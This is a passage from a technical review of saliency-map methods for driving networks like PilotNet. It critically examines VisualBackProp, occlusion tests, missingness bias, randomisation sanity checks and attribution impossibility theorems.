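In the test images, the highlights usually followed the lane markings too. Where trees or buildings shaded the road, the maps highlighted the markings visible between the shadows. Horizontal markings stayed dark, as in PilotNet's maps.

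One pair of consecutive frames comes close to a natural experiment. The left lane marking disappeared in the second frame, and the highlight moved to the right marking. The steering error (the driver's angle minus the network's) went from −2.65 to 3.21 degrees. If the driver's angle hardly changed between the frames, the network's output moved by almost six degrees, which suggests that the network had been using the left marking. But other parts of the image also changed, and this is only one pair.

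Bojarski and colleagues also link bad steering to bad cues. In one frame from a sharp turn, the error was −20.74 degrees, and they judged the highlighted region to be a poor cue for steering. The poor cue may have caused the error, or both the highlights and the steering may have been poor because the network had seldom trained on sharp turns, which are rare in most driving logs. They also judged the cue by eye, and they illustrate the link with examples, although they could have used their 20,000 test images to check whether poor highlights went with large errors.

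Another example fits the pattern less well. In three frames, the maps highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. The steering errors were −7.72, −0.72 and −3.17 degrees, so the maps highlighted this unexpected cue both when the steering was accurate and when it was not.

### Moving the highlighted regions

Bojarski and colleagues didn't rely on appearances alone. The highlighted objects looked like ones that should influence steering, so for the 2017 paper they tested whether those objects actually did. They used the following procedure:

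1. Select every pixel where the saliency map is above a threshold.
2. Dilate this region by 30 pixels, which means extending it outwards to take in nearby pixels.
3. Slide the dilated region sideways, leave the rest of the image in place, and record how much PilotNet's output changes.
4. Start again from the original image and slide only the rest.
5. For comparison, slide the whole image.

They did this for left and right shifts of various sizes. For each shift, they plotted the median change in 1/r across 200 images.

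When Bojarski and colleagues moved the salient region of an image, the steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. They concluded that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering.

Shifting the whole image is a sensible basis for comparison because it imitates a car pointing slightly the wrong way, as NVIDIA's rotated training images did. In the 209-pixel-wide images NVIDIA used for a later version, a 10-pixel shift corresponds to a turn of about 2.5 degrees.

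The shift test is much stronger evidence than the maps alone. It measures the steering command, which depends on the whole network, while VisualBackProp leaves out the fully connected layers. The test also changes the image and observes the result, which any test of reliance must do. How much we can conclude about the maps from the result depends on details of the test's design, starting with the size of the region that moved.

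PilotNet's input is 66 × 200 pixels. If the dilation adds 30 pixels on every side, a single highlighted pixel in the middle of the image becomes a 61 × 61 square, which covers 28% of the image. Each position in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of exactly this size, so this reading fits the dilation's stated purpose of allowing for the wider span of the deeper layers. But "30 pixels" could also mean the total added across both sides, which would be 15 on each. The shares of the image below are calculated for simple shapes under both readings.

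| Highlighted pixels | Share of the image after adding 30 pixels per side | Share after adding 15 pixels per side |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel in the middle | 28% | 7% |
| One vertical line from top to bottom | 31% | 16% |
| Two vertical lines, 100 columns apart | 61% | 31% |
| Three vertical lines, 60 columns apart | 91% | 47% |

Real lane lines slant, so their dilated regions would be wider still. Under the first reading, two lane lines and a parked car might leave only a tenth of the image as background. Moving the other nine-tenths would probably have almost the same effect as moving the whole image, even if the map had picked poor regions. Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the image the dilated regions covered. They chose the 30 pixels by experiment but don't say what result they were looking for. If they chose the value that gave the clearest difference between the salient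 region and the background, the dilation accounts for part of the result.

The shifts also create seams. A region that slides ten pixels to the right covers part of the background on that side and leaves a ten-pixel gap on the other. Lane lines can break at the boundary, and the road's texture can change abruptly. PilotNet had never trained on images like this, so the seams could have caused some of the change in steering.

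The seams may not matter much. The same outline separates the two regions whichever one moves, so both versions of the test have seams in roughly the same places. If seams had a strong and consistent effect on the steering, moving the background would have changed it too.

Bojarski and colleagues plotted the median change in steering, which could still have hidden an inconsistent effect. If moving the background ten pixels turned the steering left in half of the 200 images and right in the other half, the median change would be close to zero even though the steering changed in every image. A plot of the typical size of the change, regardless of direction, would have shown whether this happened.

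Bojarski and colleagues report no control in which they moved random regions of the same size as the highlighted ones. Without one, we can't tell whether the map picked out the important pixels or whether moving any large region in the middle of the road would have changed the steering as much. They could have used the map from one image to select the region to move in another. That would have kept the region's size and usual position but broken its connection with the objects in the scene. If moving these mismatched regions had changed the steering almost as much, the maps would have added little beyond the size and usual position of the important regions.

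Because the test also moves all the highlighted objects together, it can't show whether any one of them, such as the construction vehicle, affected the steering by itself. The result is good evidence that PilotNet's steering depended on the positions of the highlighted objects and their surroundings, but weak evidence that the maps located the important features precisely.

### Masking one blob at a time

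Kim and Canny tested each highlighted region by blanking out the blobs in their network's attention map one at a time. To find the blobs, their software enlarges the 10 × 20 map to the size of the 80 × 160 image, blurs it and scatters 500 random points over it, with more points where the attention is high. It then groups nearby points, discards isolated ones and outlines each group. It groups points across successive frames as well as within each image, so a blob can follow an object over time.

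Kim and Canny used about seven hours of driving from Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, and about one hour from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. By their count, 62% of the highlighted blobs in the Comma.ai data and 58% of those in the Hyundai data were spurious, meaning that setting their pixels to zero didn't make the steering prediction worse, even though the network uses its attention weights to compute the steering. PilotNet's maps come from a different method, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the results show that it is unsafe to assume a highlighted object affected the steering.

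The exact percentages depend on how much worse the prediction had to get before a blob counted as causal, which Kim and Canny don't specify. A stricter cut-off would classify more blobs as spurious. Their introduction also describes the masking differently, as setting attention weights rather than pixels to zero. The results probably come from masked pixels, because their discussion treats masking inside the network as an option for future work.

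The test also measures the prediction error, not the change in the network's output. Suppose the driver held the wheel straight and the network's output was one degree to the left. If masking a blob moved the output to one degree to the right, the error would still be one degree, and the test would class the blob as spurious even though masking it had changed the steering by two degrees. Like other occlusion tests, this one can miss a feature when another feature can substitute for it. Some of the blobs classed as spurious may therefore have influenced the steering.

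### What attention cost in accuracy

An attention map would be less useful if producing it made the network steer worse. Kim and Canny compared their network with two that had no attention, a recurrent network and one modelled on PilotNet that had the same convolutional layers as theirs. They also varied λ, the weight of a penalty that encourages the network to spread its attention over more of the image. The table gives the mean absolute error in steering angle, in degrees, on test recordings.

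| Data | PilotNet design | Recurrent, no attention | Attention, λ = 0 | Attention, λ = 10 | Attention, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Hyundai | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.19 |

The networks with attention were at most 0.07 degrees worse than the PilotNet design and up to 0.10 degrees better. Every network had larger errors on the Udacity data, which Kim and Canny attributed to the many turns at junctions. These figures are open-loop errors, so they don't show whether attention would make a car drive worse.

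In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, another network that learned to drive by imitation, and its accuracy fell. They avoided this loss, and slightly improved accuracy, by combining attention with a limit on how much information could pass through the network.

### What black patches do to a network

Setting pixels to zero replaces part of the scene with a black shape, which on a road could resemble a shadow or a dark vehicle. The network may respond to the shape itself, not only to the loss of what was there.

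Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this effect in image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions soon changed, even when they blacked out the least important patches first. With half of each image blacked out at random, the network often labelled it "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

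The bias can make a good explanation indistinguishable from a worthless one. Jain and colleagues took four rankings of which image patches mattered most to ResNet-50, one of them random, and blacked out the top patches in each. All four changed the network's answers at about the same rate. A researcher who had tested only a non-random ranking might have taken those changes as evidence that it was right. Neither the shift test nor Kim and Canny's masking includes a random comparison like this.

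Steering networks may be less vulnerable to this bias than ResNet-50, which has categories that look like a grid of black squares. A steering network only predicts how far to turn the wheel, and Kim and Canny masked one compact blob at a time, not half the image. We can't rule out the bias in their results, but we can work out its direction. If black shapes disturbed the steering by themselves, masking an irrelevant blob would often have made the prediction worse, and the blob would have counted as causal. The bias therefore casts doubt on the 38% and 42% of blobs that passed the test, but it can't easily explain why most blobs failed.

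Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. One is to black out random patches during training, so that the network learns to handle them. The other is to use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate patches. Researchers can remove patches from the set without putting anything in their place. This isn't possible with a convolutional network such as PilotNet, which needs a complete image.

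Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a remedy that needs less computation. In one of their examples, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out other parts of the scan, its answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They leave the network unchanged and train a simple linear correction to its outputs, so that its answers for masked images match those for the originals as closely as possible. This reduced the bias about as well as more computationally demanding methods, and sometimes better.

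For a steering network with a single output, a linear correction could only scale the command and add a constant. It could remove a general pull to the left caused by black patches, but not a pull whose direction depended on the patch's position. Engineers can fill the gap with realistic road instead of a black patch, although the edited image may contain its own artefacts.

### Maps as a measure of better driving

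Researchers still often judge driving networks by looking at saliency maps. *FlowAD* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps before and after a change to a driving network. After the change, important vehicles are brighter and the background is darker, which the paper presents as evidence that the network understands its surroundings better. *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) uses Grad-CAM in the same way for a simulated racing game and describes the maps of competing networks as scattered over irrelevant areas. Two driving studies from 2025 went further and measured the maps quantitatively.

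Mehraban and colleagues, who used integrated gradients to study left-hand driving, compared four ways of training a network for Australian highways. They first trained the networks on US recordings, either original or mirrored, and then trained some of them further on 30,000 frames from Queensland. They repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network than PilotNet. The table shows the share of saliency to the left of the lane and the mean squared steering error.

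| Training | PilotNet: saliency on the left | PilotNet: error | ResNet: saliency on the left | ResNet: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US roads | 25.3% | 343.59 | 16.1% | 359.57 |
| US roads, then Australian roads | 41.2% | 4.17 | 44.0% | 4.18 |
| Mirrored US roads, then Australian roads | 53.4% | 3.51 | 52.2% | 3.88 |
| Mirrored US roads | 75.0% | 930.03 | 64.9% | 824.27 |

ResNet shows the same pattern as PilotNet. The network with the most saliency on the left steers worst, but among the other three, the error falls as the saliency moves left. Training on Australian roads produced by far the largest improvement. Mirroring the US images beforehand reduced the remaining error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet.

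Mehraban and colleagues suggest that the networks trained only on mirrored images learned wrong associations from reversed road signs and other details. Another possible explanation is that they mirrored the images without reversing the steering angles, a step they don't mention. In that case, a road that bent right in a mirrored image would have carried a label for steering left. The mirrored PilotNet's predictions did tend to go the wrong way, with a fitted slope of −0.47 on a plot of predicted against actual angles, where a perfect match would be 1. This isn't conclusive, because the slope was also negative, at −0.18, for the PilotNet trained on unmirrored US roads.

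The study measured where the saliency fell and how far the predictions were from the driver's steering. It didn't alter anything on the left of the road to see whether the steering changed, so it can't show that the extra saliency on the left caused the improvement.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the feature maps themselves easier to interpret. They started with TCP, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera, the car's speed and route information. To its training objective they added a diversity loss, which rewards feature maps for being active in different places:

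diversity loss = −Σ (largest value at each position across all the feature maps)

Before adding up the values, the software rescales each feature map so that its values sum to at most 1, with weaker maps counting for less. Suppose two equally strong maps have two positions each. If both maps are [1, 0], the largest values at the two positions are 1 and 0, and the loss is −1. If one map is [1, 0] and the other is [0, 1], the largest values are 1 and 1, and the loss is −2. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the second arrangement.

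On a set of simulated test routes, the new network had an average driving score of 61.9 out of 100 over five runs, compared with 53.1 for the original network. It completed 98% of the route instead of 88%, and ran fewer red lights but more stop signs. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain that the original network often drove slowly enough to satisfy the stop-sign rule by accident.

To evaluate the maps, they used EigenCam, which summarises the image encoder's last feature maps by their main pattern of variation. Like VisualBackProp, it does not reflect how later layers use those features. They compared the highlighted areas with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the average share of a box that was highlighted rose from 9% to 30%, and gains were similar in the other three towns.

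Those gains seem to have come from highlighting more of the image rather than from aiming the highlights better. In that town, the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the boxes stayed at about 2%. For the maps to cover three times as much of the boxes at the same share, the total highlighted area must have grown about threefold, though this estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages.

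Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the amount of saliency with the steering. TCP has two branches that produce steering, one directly and one by planning a path. With the diversity loss, the correlations were +0.122 for the direct branch and +0.186 for the path branch. Without it, they were −0.223 and −0.060. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn interpret the positive values as a sign that the network attended to cues relevant to driving.

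Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. With the diversity loss, saliency accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in steering in the direct branch and 3.5% in the path branch. In the original network, it accounted for 5.0% in the direct branch. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn describe the change in the direct branch as a threefold improvement, but their ratio of 0.30 means that the relationship became about three times weaker. It's also unclear why a positive correlation should be better. If steering right has a positive sign, as is usual in CARLA, a positive correlation would only mean that saliency was slightly higher when the car turned right.

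## Does a highlighted region show what the network relies on?

Bojarski and colleagues presented VisualBackProp as a way to verify that a network bases its predictions on reasonable cues, such as lane markings, other cars and the edges of the road. The reasoning seems simple: the map highlights the lane line, so the network steers by the lane line. But the conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

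1. The map depends on how the network computes its steering command.
2. A region with a high score has a large effect on the command.
3. The place that lights up identifies the feature that the network uses.
4. Everything the network relies on can appear in the map.
5. What someone sees in a few chosen frames is true of the network's driving in general.

If any of them is false, the network may still rely on the lane line, but the map is not good evidence that it does.

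### A map that ignores the final layers

The small network used earlier to explain Grad-CAM shows how a saliency map can be independent of the steering command. Its last convolutional layer has two feature maps, [0, 4] and [4, 0]. Suppose the network adds up the values in each feature map, multiplies each total by a final weight and adds the results. With weights of +0.001 and −0.002, the command is 0.004 − 0.008 = −0.004, a left turn with a radius of 250 metres. The table shows the effect of changing only the final weights.

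| Final weights | Steering command | Contribution of each position | VisualBackProp's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.001, −0.002 | −0.004 (left) | −0.008, +0.004 | [2, 2] |
| −0.001, +0.002 | +0.004 (right) | +0.008, −0.004 | [2, 2] |
| +0.003, 0 | +0.012 (right) | 0, +0.012 | [2, 2] |
| 0, 0 | 0 (straight) | 0, 0 | [2, 2] |

In the last row, nothing in the image affects the steering, yet VisualBackProp produces the same map as in the first row.

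PilotNet's maps would also stay the same if an engineer replaced all 120,871 parameters in its fully connected layers with random numbers. Based on the published layer sizes, fully connected layers hold about 85% and 76% of the weights in the two networks that Bojarski and colleagues trained on the Udacity recordings, a larger share than in PilotNet.

All the layers train together to reduce the steering error, so the convolutional filters that the later layers use should respond to features useful for steering. But if the later weights for a filter are close to zero, training hardly changes that filter. It keeps roughly its initial random weights and still responds to edges and patches of colour, and VisualBackProp averages its feature map in with the rest.

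Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, make the same criticism of VisualBackProp and propose a modified version. They trained an electric wheelchair by behavioural cloning to follow a rectangular course and stop at a sign. Their version starts from the fully connected layers and goes back through each one by setting the largest 10% of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0. It also rescales every layer's activations to between 0 and 1, because a few very large activations can otherwise blur the whole map.

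The modified map highlighted the stop sign, as Kobayashi and Enomoto had hoped. It depends on which weights in the fully connected layers are largest, but their exact sizes still have no effect. Kobayashi and Enomoto judged the map by whether it matched what the driver would look at, but a match doesn't show whether the wheelchair's network used the sign.

### Randomising the network

The same question applies to every saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) investigated it by making a saliency map from a trained image classifier, replacing the network's weights with random ones, and making the map again for the same image. If the two maps look alike, the method can't be showing what the network learned. In the main version of the test, they replaced the weights one layer or block at a time, from the output layer back towards the image.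 This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same map however much of the network was random, so they failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it goes back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map.

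After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the scores' plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A steering map that showed only absolute values would therefore hide this change.

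Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks classified new images no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily mistake this for a sensible explanation.

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures similar to saliency maps without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nodes around it are active. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, neighbouring nodes are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout the area. At an edge, the pattern of active nodes changes, which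 changes the gradient. The edge therefore shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are. Someone who expects the network to use that edge may take the map as confirmation.

A lane line is one of the strongest edges in a road image, so a saliency method that only detects edges would highlight it whether or not the network relies on it. This is a serious worry for steering networks. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test VisualBackProp, but the crosswalk that stays dark in PilotNet's maps and the way the Udacity maps change during training suggest that VisualBackProp does more than detect edges.

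### Replies to the randomisation tests

Two later papers dispute what a failed test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result. A picture of a handwritten digit, for example, contains nothing else for a network to respond to. A random network therefore responds to the digit, as a trained network should, and their maps look alike even if the saliency method is working perfectly.

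Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would differ from a random network's. In one, they placed photographs from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs with a random network but only the espresso with the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method is useless for explanation if it doesn't depend on the network, but they worry that a carefully designed test may be too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad ones.

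Many road scenes have the same problem as the digits. An untrained filter would respond to the lane lines, and a good steering network should probably use them too. If a map highlights them, we can't tell whether the network has learned to use them or is only responding as an untrained filter would. The crosswalk scene is more informative because, like the espresso and the baboon, it contains two sets of strong edges, and only one of them helps with steering.

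Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures success. A common similarity measure depends on how the pixel values of two maps vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together, so they count as very different, and a method that produced pure noise would pass with one of the best possible scores. Maps made from plain gradients are rather noisy, which may explain part of their success on the test.

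Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map whatever the upper weights are. They randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, and made maps with LRP. Many areas, including a lake and some grass, were marked as unimportant both before and after. In ResNet-34, where connections carry activations past some layers unchanged, the network's outputs before and after they randomised a layer were still correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

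When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image instead, the ranking of the methods reversed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of covering regions much better than plain or integrated gradients. They conclude that nobody should accept or reject a saliency method on the randomisation test alone.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test, to a new type of image classifier, and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions. But Binder and colleagues' noise example shows that a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong places, so that conclusion doesn't follow from low similarity.

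Neither reply solves VisualBackProp's problem with the final layers. Yona and Greenfeld's argument is about unlucky choices of images, but changing the fully connected weights leaves VisualBackProp's map the same for every image and every task. Binder and colleagues' argument justifies some similarity between the maps, but not identical maps for a network that steers left, one that steers right and one that ignores the image.

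### Bright regions with no effect

Even a method that includes the final layers can give a high score to a region that doesn't affect the steering. The simplest cause is that the region's effects cancel out. Suppose the two feature maps in the small network were both [4, 0], with final weights of +0.002 and −0.002. The first position would move the command right by 0.008 through one map and left by 0.008 through the other. Removing that part of the image would leave the steering unchanged, but VisualBackProp's average would still be [4, 0], so only the first position would be bright.

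Redundancy causes a different problem. Imagine a network in a left-hand bend that uses whichever lane line is easier to see:

command = −0.020 × max(left line, right line)

Each line has a visibility from 0 (hidden) to 1 (clear). When both lines are clear, covering either one doesn't change the command, but covering both changes it from −0.020 to zero. If reliance means that changing a feature by itself changes the output, the network relies on the pair of lines but on neither line alone, which a single number for each line cannot represent.

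Redundancy affects pixels even more than lane lines. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle is still recognisable when any one pixel is missing, but much harder to recognise without a wheel. The wheel's importance can't be worked out from the importance of its pixels, since each pixel is unimportant alone.

Occlusion maps can also give high scores to the wrong regions because the unfamiliar values that replace a region can themselves lower the network's confidence, an effect called missingness bias. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a bird, which the network identified as a ptarmigan with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16, so by that measure the background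 mattered more than the bird.

To address this, they trained a second network to fill each 8 × 8 pixel gap with plausible content based on the 24 × 24 pixel area around it. With this filling, changes to the background had little effect, and the map highlighted the bird.

With realistic filling, a region gets a high score only if it is both relevant and hard to predict from its surroundings, as Yi and colleagues note. A small patch of a solid lane line is easy to predict, because the line continues above and below it. The second network would probably fill the line back in, so the steering would stay the same and the line would get a low score even if the steering network relied on it. Larger patches would reduce the problem but locate the feature less precisely.

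Another approach is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and train a new network without them. If accuracy drops, the pixels contained useful information. Srinivas and Fleuret object that the new network may learn to use parts of the image that the original network had ignored, so the result no longer explains the original.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can be no better than guessing at whether the output changes when a feature changes a little. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would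 get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Four imaginary networks illustrate the difficulty. Each steers according to how visible a single lane line is, from 0 in the black baseline to 1 in the actual image. The steering command changes linearly between the points in the table.

| Network | Command at 0 | Command at 0.5 | Command at 1 | Score for the line | Does fading the line slightly change the steering? |
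|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.010 | −0.020 | −0.020 | Yes |
| B | 0 | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.020 | No |
| C | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 | 0 | Yes |
| D | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0 | No |

With one feature, completeness makes the score equal the last command minus the first. Networks A and B get the same score, but only A responds to slight fading. C and D both get zero, though C responds to slight fading more strongly than A does. In these examples, the score equals the effect of blacking out the line, but it doesn't show how the network responds to fading. When features interact, as in the example with two redundant lane lines, the score doesn't give the effect of blacking one out either.

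Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any behaviour one might want to test. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a network is sensitive to a feature. In the worst case, the rate of correctly identifying sensitive networks and the rate of correctly identifying insensitive ones add up to no more than 1. That is no better than flipping a coin, which gives a rate of 0.5 for each.

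The proof assumes that the feature can vary over some range around its present value, and that the baseline lies outside that range, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the possible networks include ones that combine any given behaviour near the image with any chosen piecewise-linear function further away. Large enough networks with ReLUs can do this. If the network were a simple weighted sum of its inputs, the theorem would not apply and the scores would be informative.

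The theorem covers all possible networks, but training might produce mostly well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with trained classifiers, using ten networks for each of eight datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could identify which features the output was sensitive to, and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all cases. On data in tables, such as credit applications, plain gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method they tried performed close to guessing.

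The image result is limited evidence about steering. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and changed one at a time. Understanding steering requires knowing whether a network relies on larger features, such as lane lines, for which scores might be more reliable. The networks they tested also classified small pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles, so the experiments don't show how well any method works on road images.

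Bilodeau and colleagues drew a function at random from a family of very simple one-input functions. Under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed more than a quarter of the time with the direction in which the output was changing. A map that colours regions by whether they turn the car left or right could be wrong in the same way.

The theorems don't cover plain gradients or VisualBackProp, whose scores don't add up to the steering command. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly shows how the output responds to a small enough change in the input, but the change may have to be much smaller than the fading of a real lane line.

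Their alternative is to change the feature many times and run the network each time. For one feature, the chance of catching a sensitive network after n random changes is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest change in the output worth detecting, and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when several features vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. At 30 frames a second, the first PilotNet would take about 11 minutes to do this for a single image.

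### Where the light falls and what it stands for

Suppose a saliency map highlights the lane line, and the line does affect the steering. The network could be responding to the step in brightness at the line's edge, its white colour, its distance from the bottom corner of the image, a strip of darker asphalt beside it, or something the camera or software added in the same place. The map would highlight the same pixels in every case, but the network would drive differently depending on which of these it used if the lines were yellow, the paint was worn or the camera was newly mounted.

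VisualBackProp averages the feature maps, which discards information that could help to tell these possibilities apart. Each filter responds to its own pattern, so knowing which filters were active at the line would be a clue to what they had detected. PilotNet's last convolutional layer has 64 maps, and an average of 1 could come from one map at 64 and the rest at zero, or from all 64 maps at 1.

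The bright place may even be the wrong place within the 61 × 61 pixel patch that each position in PilotNet's last convolutional layer covers. Here is the earlier one-dimensional example with a different last value in the shallow map:

deep average, scaled up: [0, 0, 2, 2]

shallow average: [5, 1, 3, 4]

product: [0, 0, 6, 8]

Suppose the deep filter has a weight of zero for the fourth position and responds only to the third. The fourth is still brighter in the map, because something there activated the shallow layer. In a road image, a deep filter could respond to the shadow beside a parked car while the map highlights a lane line in the same patch.

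Motzkus and Bernhard encountered several of these problems in GTRS, a recent driving model that scores many possible trajectories and chooses the best. They used LRP to trace individual internal features back to the camera image. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. A heatmap highlighting the car would not by itself show which of these properties mattered.

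They also list features that a heatmap can hardly display, such as the hue of the image, the lighting and the weather. These features belong to the whole scene, so a heatmap would have to highlight the entire image or misleadingly highlight only part of it. The way GTRS's convolutional layers step across its wide input image also produced strong scores near the centre that could hide the real signal. Drivers usually look towards the centre of the road, so this artefact could easily be mistaken for good attention.

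### Things that can't light up

A saliency map of the camera image can't show that a network relies on the ego state, such as the car's speed. If a network had the inertia problem, the map would still highlight part of the image, even though the speed input was keeping the car stopped.

Something absent from the scene has no pixels to highlight. One part of GTRS scores how well each trajectory obeys traffic lights, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that it gives the highest score when the scene contains no traffic light. The score depends on the absence of a red light. They note that activity-based methods are best at tracing what is present, and they suggest training future models to detect violations instead, so that a high value corresponds to something visible.

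An object can also matter by keeping a node inactive. Suppose a node receives the left kerb's signal minus the right kerb's, and both equal 1. The difference is zero, so the ReLU outputs zero and VisualBackProp gives neither kerb any score through this node. If the right kerb disappears, the node's activation rises to 1 and the steering may change. The network relied on the right kerb, although it was dark on the map. A dark region is therefore safe to ignore only if the network's layers don't respond to it at all.

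Some of the steering command may not come from the image. A network's output layer adds a constant, and if that constant is −0.001, the car pulls slightly to the left in every scene. Srinivas and Fleuret show that changing this constant by any amount leaves gradient maps unchanged. An engineer who used such a map to look for the cause of the pull would find nothing, or would mistakenly blame a bright region.

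VisualBackProp's final rescaling makes this mistake more likely. Even if PilotNet's command hardly depended on the image, NVIDIA's monitor would still have shown vivid highlights. Integrated gradients can avoid this if the display keeps the original units. If all the scores in a frame add up to 0.0001, the image as a whole has changed the command by only the curvature of a bend with a radius of 10 kilometres. Large scores with opposite signs could cancel out in that total, so the display needs to show the individual values too.

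Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera image from the input to another driving model, iPad, and found that the model's internal features did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. The model therefore apparently did not use the rear camera, at least on their test data. If each camera's saliency map had been rescaled separately to full brightness, any trace of activity could have made the rear camera look as important as the others.

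### From chosen frames to general claims

People often generalise from a few saliency maps to a rule about behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) examined how often researchers check such rules for agents that play Atari games. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. One was that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and prepared for a new race. Researchers ran further experiments for only three of the 46 claims, and one of those experiments only collected more saliency maps.

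Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind. They used a version of the games that let them change the state of play, for example by moving a wall of bricks. The game then drew a normal screen, so the network received a realistic image with no grey squares or blurred patches.

The first claim came from *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The map for one frame highlighted the tunnel brightly, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlight grew stronger for moves in one direction and weaker for moves in the other. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole arrangement, including the ball and paddle. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the original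 frame was poor evidence for a general rule about tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured the highlights, not how often the paddle sent the ball towards the moved tunnel, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

In *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies, the maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position on a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned different rewards in each case and often died early, especially when the numbers changed erratically, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. Across these interventions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.274.

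This result partly supports the maps. They highlighted the score, which a human player would hardly use to choose a move, and changing it did affect the agent's play. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score or when changing it would harm the agent's play.

The third claim was that the saliency maps highlight enemies that come close. Atrey and colleagues had noticed this while watching the maps, but measurements over 1,000 frames did not confirm it. The correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero.

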